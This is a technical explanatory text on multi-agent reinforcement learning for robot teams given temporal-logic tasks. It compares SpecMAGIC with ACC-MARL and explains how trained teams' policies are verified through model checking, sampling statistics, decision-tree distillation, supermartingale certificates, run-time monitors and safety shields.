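The low-level policies are a multi-agent version of GenZ-LTL. Training took about six hours on one graphics card. In the tests, the robots had up to 2,000 steps, and each result combines five training runs with 100 test runs each. "Familiar" formulas have the same form as those used to train ACC-MARL, while "harder" ones need longer sequences of subtasks. The table shows success and violation rates in percent.

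| Formula contains | Familiar | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks only | 95 / 4 | 96 / 4 |
| Tasks and prerequisites | 94 / 5 | 84 / 10 |
| Tasks and headcounts | 95 / 5 | 94 / 6 |
| All three | 91 / 7 | 83 / 8 |
| Individual tasks only, ACC-MARL | 21 / 66 | 4 / 74 |

Longer individual tasks didn't hurt SpecMAGIC's performance, but prerequisites did, probably because one slow robot holds up the others. Adding prerequisites to the harder formulas raised the average time to success from 380 steps to 634.

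These violation rates appear to include collisions, unlike those in SpecRLBench. On simple formulas that only require robots to reach zones, ACC-MARL had a violation rate of 19% and SpecMAGIC 2%. Such formulas forbid nothing, so the violations were probably collisions.

The gap between the two methods is weaker evidence about planning than it seems. ACC-MARL assumes that every agent observes the full state, and it was originally tested on grids, whereas the robots here moved continuously and sensed their surroundings by LiDAR. Both methods had 15 million training steps, but SpecMAGIC used them to practise single subtasks, while ACC-MARL had to learn to respond to whole combinations of automata. SpecMAGIC's policies also treat avoid conditions and collisions as hard constraints, and about two-thirds or more of ACC-MARL's runs ended in violations. Even on the simple reach-only formulas, ACC-MARL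 succeeded 77% of the time and SpecMAGIC 97%, so much of the difference was present even when no long-term planning was needed. The label "harder" refers to ACC-MARL's training tasks, since SpecMAGIC never trains on formulas.

In another comparison, Guo and colleagues kept the same low-level policies but planned by searching the full product automaton instead of by random sampling. Success and violation rates were about the same, but the search took much longer. With four or more robots, it found no plan within ten minutes.

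### Larger teams

The next table shows how the planner scales on formulas with all three kinds of component. The times are presumably in seconds and don't include building the automata.

| Robots | States in the full automaton | Nodes in the tree | Attempts | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 65 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1,789 | 10 | 320 | 0.17 |
| 10 | more than 118,814 | 13 | 477 | 8.64 |

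The program couldn't finish building the full automaton for ten robots within an hour, so that figure is only a lower bound. The tree, in contrast, stays very small. From five robots to ten, the number of attempts grows by half but the planning time grows about fiftyfold, so most of the extra time probably goes into finding candidate sequences for the separate components. The headcounts are the likely cause, since Async can need a very large automaton.

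The policies also work in teams of a different size from the one they trained in. When the team size is the same in training and testing, success declines slightly as the team grows. Policies trained with three robots do noticeably worse in a team of ten, where the floor is more crowded. Policies trained with five do better in that team than those trained with three. Moving to a smaller team does not reduce success.

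### Endless tasks with three robots

For endless tasks, the planner repeats each component's cycle a fixed number of times and plans again as the robots progress. ACC-MARL can't be tested on these tasks because it uses finite automata. Guo and colleagues count each component's accepting visits and report the lowest count, so neglecting one component lowers the score.

| Formula contains | Accepting visits | Violation rate |
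|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks only | 10.7 | 5% |
| Tasks and prerequisites | 6.0 | 15% |
| Tasks and headcounts | 10.5 | 5% |
| All three | 5.6 | 16% |

Prerequisites nearly halve the number of rounds and triple the violation rate. They use EachReq, so a robot has to wait for a teammate before every visit.

The headcounts seem to add almost no difficulty, but the test formulas made them easy to satisfy. Each formula allows at most one robot in zones of some colour, either at a time or over the whole run, and only one of the three robots needs to go there, so the limit never forces two robots to take turns. A formula in which all three had to keep visiting blue, one at a time, would be a harder test. Guo and colleagues also left out persistence, reasoning that robots no longer interact much once they have settled in their zones.

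## Verifying and monitoring trained teams

The success rates reported for SpecMAGIC and competing methods come from counting successes in test runs. A designer can also calculate a trained team's satisfaction probability from a model, monitor each run as it happens, or install a filter to block actions that would break a rule.

### From a joint policy to a probability

The Markov chain that results from fixing every robot's policy has the transition probabilities

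P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′)

where the sum covers all joint actions a. If the robots choose separately, π(a | s) is the product of their individual probabilities.

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM analyzes the product of this chain and the formula's automaton. This product has the same structure as the product game.

Take (¬m1) U g0, whose automaton has the states "waiting", "done" and "failed". Robot 0 is in cell A of a corridor. Cell B comes next, then the green zone. At each step it drives one cell forward with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits. Robot 1 stands beside magenta and enters it with probability 0.1 at each step. If we merge all product states in which the automaton is done, and likewise those in which it has failed, four states remain:

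| From | To A, waiting | To B, waiting | To done | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, waiting | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, waiting | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.50 includes the case in which robot 1 enters magenta just as robot 0 reaches green, which the formula allows. If x_A and x_B are the satisfaction probabilities from the first two states, then

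x_B = 0.50 + 0.45x_B and x_A = 0.45x_A + 0.45x_B

so x_B = 10/11, or about 0.909, and x_A = 90/121, or about 0.744. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for millions of states.

For endless tasks, the checker must also find the sets of states that the chain never leaves once it enters and in which it visits every state infinitely often. A finite chain eventually enters one of these sets with probability 1. With a deterministic Büchi automaton, the run satisfies the formula exactly when that set contains an accepting state, so the checker computes the probability of reaching such a set. Some formulas, such as FG y0, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, but the checker can handle them with a deterministic automaton that has a different acceptance condition.

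To test ALMANAC, Hammond and colleagues exported each learned policy to PRISM, together with the game and the formulas. They point out that samples can be misleading because ψ may hold at every sampled state even though G ψ has probability 0. For example, if robot 0 enters yellow with probability 0.0001 at each step, about 90% of 1,000-step runs never enter it, but G ¬y0 fails with probability 1.

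The comparison needed the learned policy's score, which can be computed from the equations above alone, and the best possible score, which requires a search over joint policies. PRISM could do this search for at most two formulas.

### Why neural policies are harder to check

A robot with LiDAR has a continuous position, heading and speed, so its states cannot be listed in a table. The checker has to analyze whole regions of states and every output the neural network could produce in each region.

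*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs. A single-decision check might test whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose "forward", given a certain amount of sensor noise. Even this problem is NP-hard, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with network size. On one benchmark in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. An approximate method found about 91% of them in 13 seconds.

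Verifying that a trained team satisfies an LTL formula requires checking whole runs. Verification programs usually overestimate the set of states the robots can reach, and the overestimate grows with every step. The formula's automaton and each additional robot add more states. If the policies have memory, the program must also work out which memory contents can occur.

Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent in a cooperative team separately and counting a violation if any agent can produce an unsafe output. They leave open when such checks are enough. Separate checks are not enough for G ¬(m0 ∧ m1), because whether one robot can safely enter magenta depends on whether the other is there.

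### Estimating the probability from runs

Simulation avoids these difficulties because it only requires running the policies. Suppose that 80 of 100 independent runs satisfy a formula. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 100, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.80 ± 0.078

or about 72% to 88%. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability. Halving the width takes four times as many runs, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 6,100.

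This approximation fails near 0 and 1. If none of the 100 runs contains a violation, the approximation gives a margin of zero, but a team that violates the formula 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing 100 clean runs. Showing that violations are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Undecided runs need separate treatment. If 80 of 100 runs succeed, 6 violate the formula and 14 time out, the interval above describes success within the time limit. Without a limit, between 80% and 94% of these runs could have succeeded, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

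The interval also applies to only one trained team. Testing five separately trained teams 100 times each does not give 500 independent samples of the training method, because runs of the same team share its strengths and faults. Klukas and Neary also rely on such estimates to check their contracts.

### Replacing the networks with decision trees

Another approach is to check a simpler copy of the policy. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. They trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

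They then translated the trees into PRISM models and checked 18 properties in probabilistic computation tree logic, which puts limits on the probabilities of temporal conditions. One property was that the probability of F collision is at most 1%. To keep the models small, they checked collisions for one pair of drones at a time and added up the results. The sum is a valid upper limit if the figure for each pair is correct, but they estimated the behaviour of the other drones in each model from 1,000 recorded runs.

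The five-drone team passed 16 of the 18 checks, including all five safety checks, in 52 minutes. It failed the other two because it did not capture all three targets often enough (43.8% against a required 50%) and the drones did not specialise enough.

These results are about the trees. If a tree and its network disagree on a fraction ε of decisions, the bound that Farooq and Iqbal prove allows the failure probability to rise by Hε over H steps. Here that is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which says nothing about a probability. They therefore also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes:

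| Event | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The simulation is the stronger evidence about the networks. The main advantage of the trees is that people can read them.

With seven drones, the collision estimate is 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in the 21 pairwise figures could add up to 1.68 percentage points, and conclude that the total would still be well below 1%. But in that worst case the total would be 2.09%, which exceeds the limit.

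### Certificates

A certificate is a function that proves a bound without listing every state. For a safety rule, the certificate can be a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failed state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Such a function is called a supermartingale, and its value at the start is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing.

In the corridor example, let V be 0.3 in A, 0.1 in B, 0 in "done" and 1 in "failed". From A, the average value after one step is 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.28, which is below 0.3. From B, it is 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.095, which is below 0.1. The team therefore fails with probability at most 0.3. Checking this certificate does not require solving the equations for the exact probability, which is about 0.256.

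This V doesn't show that robot 0 ever reaches green. Showing that requires a second function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the task ends.

Researchers have extended supermartingale certificates to LTL and other omega-regular properties in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects these certificates with the value functions of reinforcement learning.

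A team with a fixed joint policy is a single random process, so a certificate can in principle cover it. In a continuous space, however, V must depend on every robot's state, and the averaging condition must hold everywhere. If V is a neural network, checking that condition is another network verification problem. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods move the verification problem rather than remove it, and they list multi-agent verification as an open challenge.

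### Monitoring a run

A run-time monitor reads the labels as the team acts. It reports "satisfied" after a good prefix, "violated" after a bad one and "undecided" otherwise. It needs only correct labels and the formula's automaton, not a model of the environment or the policies.

The table applies three monitors to the same run. The last formula gives robot 1 at most three steps to respond.

| Step | True propositions | (¬m1) U g0 | G(b0 → F y1) | G(b0 → F y1) with a three-step limit |
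|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | b0 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | y1 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | g0 | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | b0, m1 | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | none | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | none | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 7 | none | satisfied | undecided | violated |

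The reach-avoid verdict is final at step 3, so robot 1's visit to magenta at step 4 does not change it. If robot 1 had been in magenta at step 2, the verdict would have been "violated" from then on.

The monitor for the response rule without a limit can only report "undecided". It becomes more useful if it also shows the automaton's state, so that an operator can see that a request has been pending since step 4.

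Separate monitors for the parts of a formula can miss a violation of the whole formula. For F b0 ∧ G ¬b0, a monitor for each half reports "undecided" at first, while a monitor for the conjunction reports "violated" immediately because no trace satisfies it.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) combines monitoring with certificates. Farooq and Iqbal also recommend monitoring after deployment, since conditions may differ from those in their model. But a monitor that reports a collision only when it happens cannot prevent it.

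### Central shields

A shield checks actions before the robots carry them out. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to multi-agent learning. Its central shield checks the robots' joint action and, only if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one, changing as few robots' actions as possible. The robots whose actions it changed receive a penalty.

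To find the safe actions, a program builds a rough model of the environment and combines it with the automaton for the safety formula. It starts with all the product states in which the formula has not been violated. It then removes every state in which no joint action is sure to keep the team within the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield allows only actions that stay within the final set. Looking ahead matters when a robot is moving too fast to stop, because blocking its last move before magenta would be too late.

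In the corridor example, a shield that keeps robot 1 out of magenta until robot 0 reaches green raises the satisfaction probability from 0.744 to 1. But the shield enforces only the safety part, (¬m1) W g0, so success also depends on robot 0 continuing to drive. A shield cannot help enforce G(b0 → F y1), because no single action violates that rule.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four grid maps with two robots each, using an existing algorithm called CQ-learning. Each factored shield in the last column covers one block of the map. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

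| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both types of shield eliminated collisions. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps. The robots still took a random action 5% of the time in these tests, which may explain some of the collisions without a shield.

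Larger penalties for collisions were not a good substitute. On two of the maps, robots trained as independent learners avoided the penalty by giving up on reaching their targets.

The central method could not produce shields for more than two robots on these maps. With factored shields, each robot requests to leave one shield and join the next as it moves. Factored shields handled four robots in a different environment. Over 20,000 training episodes, they reduced collisions from about 207 to zero in one task and from about 14,419 to zero in another, although the reward in the second task was lower than without shields. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead computes shields during the run and can merge those of nearby robots.

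### A shield for each agent

If every robot has its own shield and the robots don't communicate, each shield has to guard against anything the other robots might do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Choosing 1 is like driving through a doorway that has room for one robot. A central shield can let either robot through, but separate shields have to stop both because neither robot can rule out that the other will go.

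Promises between robots solve this problem. For example, if robot 1 promises to stay out of the doorway and its own shield enforces the promise, robot 0's shield can let robot 0 through. The method tests sets of promises before training. A set passes if the promises together imply the team's safety formula and the shields can always offer every robot at least one action that keeps all the promises. During training, the team learns which approved set earns the most reward.

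In one of the six test environments, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The third robot must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, its shield has to keep it out of the doorways, since the others might step off their plates. In three of the environments, no ordinary set of separate shields could enforce the chosen formula. Where such shields existed, promises increased the reward and brought it closer to that of a shielded central learner. The published curves show only reward, because safety follows from the proof if the model is correct.

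*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also uses promises, but puts the agents in a fixed order, so that each relies only on those before it.

Separate shields are harder to build when robots see only part of the floor. In Yang and Yoshida (2026), *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its robot has seen and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. The table shows results for robots that choose at random among the permitted actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. The cautious shield mostly keeps robots where they are, while the permissive one allows as many moves as the method can show to be safe.

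| Robots | Shield | Range of sight | Collided | Shield failed | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | permissive | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | none | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

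"Shield failed" means that the shield found no action sure to be safe. The zero in the collision column is less reassuring when failures are common, because a real robot must still act when the shield fails, and even stopping may be unsafe.

### What a positive verdict does not cover

All these methods rely on accurate labels. If a camera misses robot 1 in magenta, a monitor can report "satisfied" for a run that broke the rule, and a shield can allow the next bad action. The proof for contract-based shields requires the simplified model to preserve the truth of every proposition in the formulas. On a physical robot, meeting this requirement depends on the sensors and has to be tested separately.

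The formula may also be wrong, or hold only vacuously. For G(b0 → F y1), a designer can detect vacuity by also computing the probability of F b0. Calculations like this don't reveal a missing F or a misplaced bracket, so someone still has to look at example traces.

A verdict can also change when the world differs from the model. If robot 1 in the corridor example enters magenta with probability 0.2 per step instead of 0.1, the satisfaction probability drops from 0.744 to 0.556. Farooq and Iqbal started their drones at random positions and warn that the results may not hold if the drones start close together.

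The shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues and the contract-based shields are less sensitive to wrong probabilities, because they depend only on which outcomes are possible. An outcome missing from the model, such as a skid on a wet floor, can still make them fail. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build single-agent shields from ranges of transition probabilities learned from samples. These shields guarantee safety with high confidence even though the exact probabilities are unknown.

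Finally, the verification result covers only the agents in the model, with the policies they had at the time. Retraining one robot changes the Markov chain, so the team needs a new check. The result also doesn't cover agents outside the model, such as a visitor who walks through the doorway. A designer can allow for such agents by leaving their actions unspecified and computing the worst case, as Yang and Yoshida do for their robots' policies. In the corridor example, the worst-case satisfaction probability over robot 1's actions is zero, because robot 1 can enter magenta on the first step.
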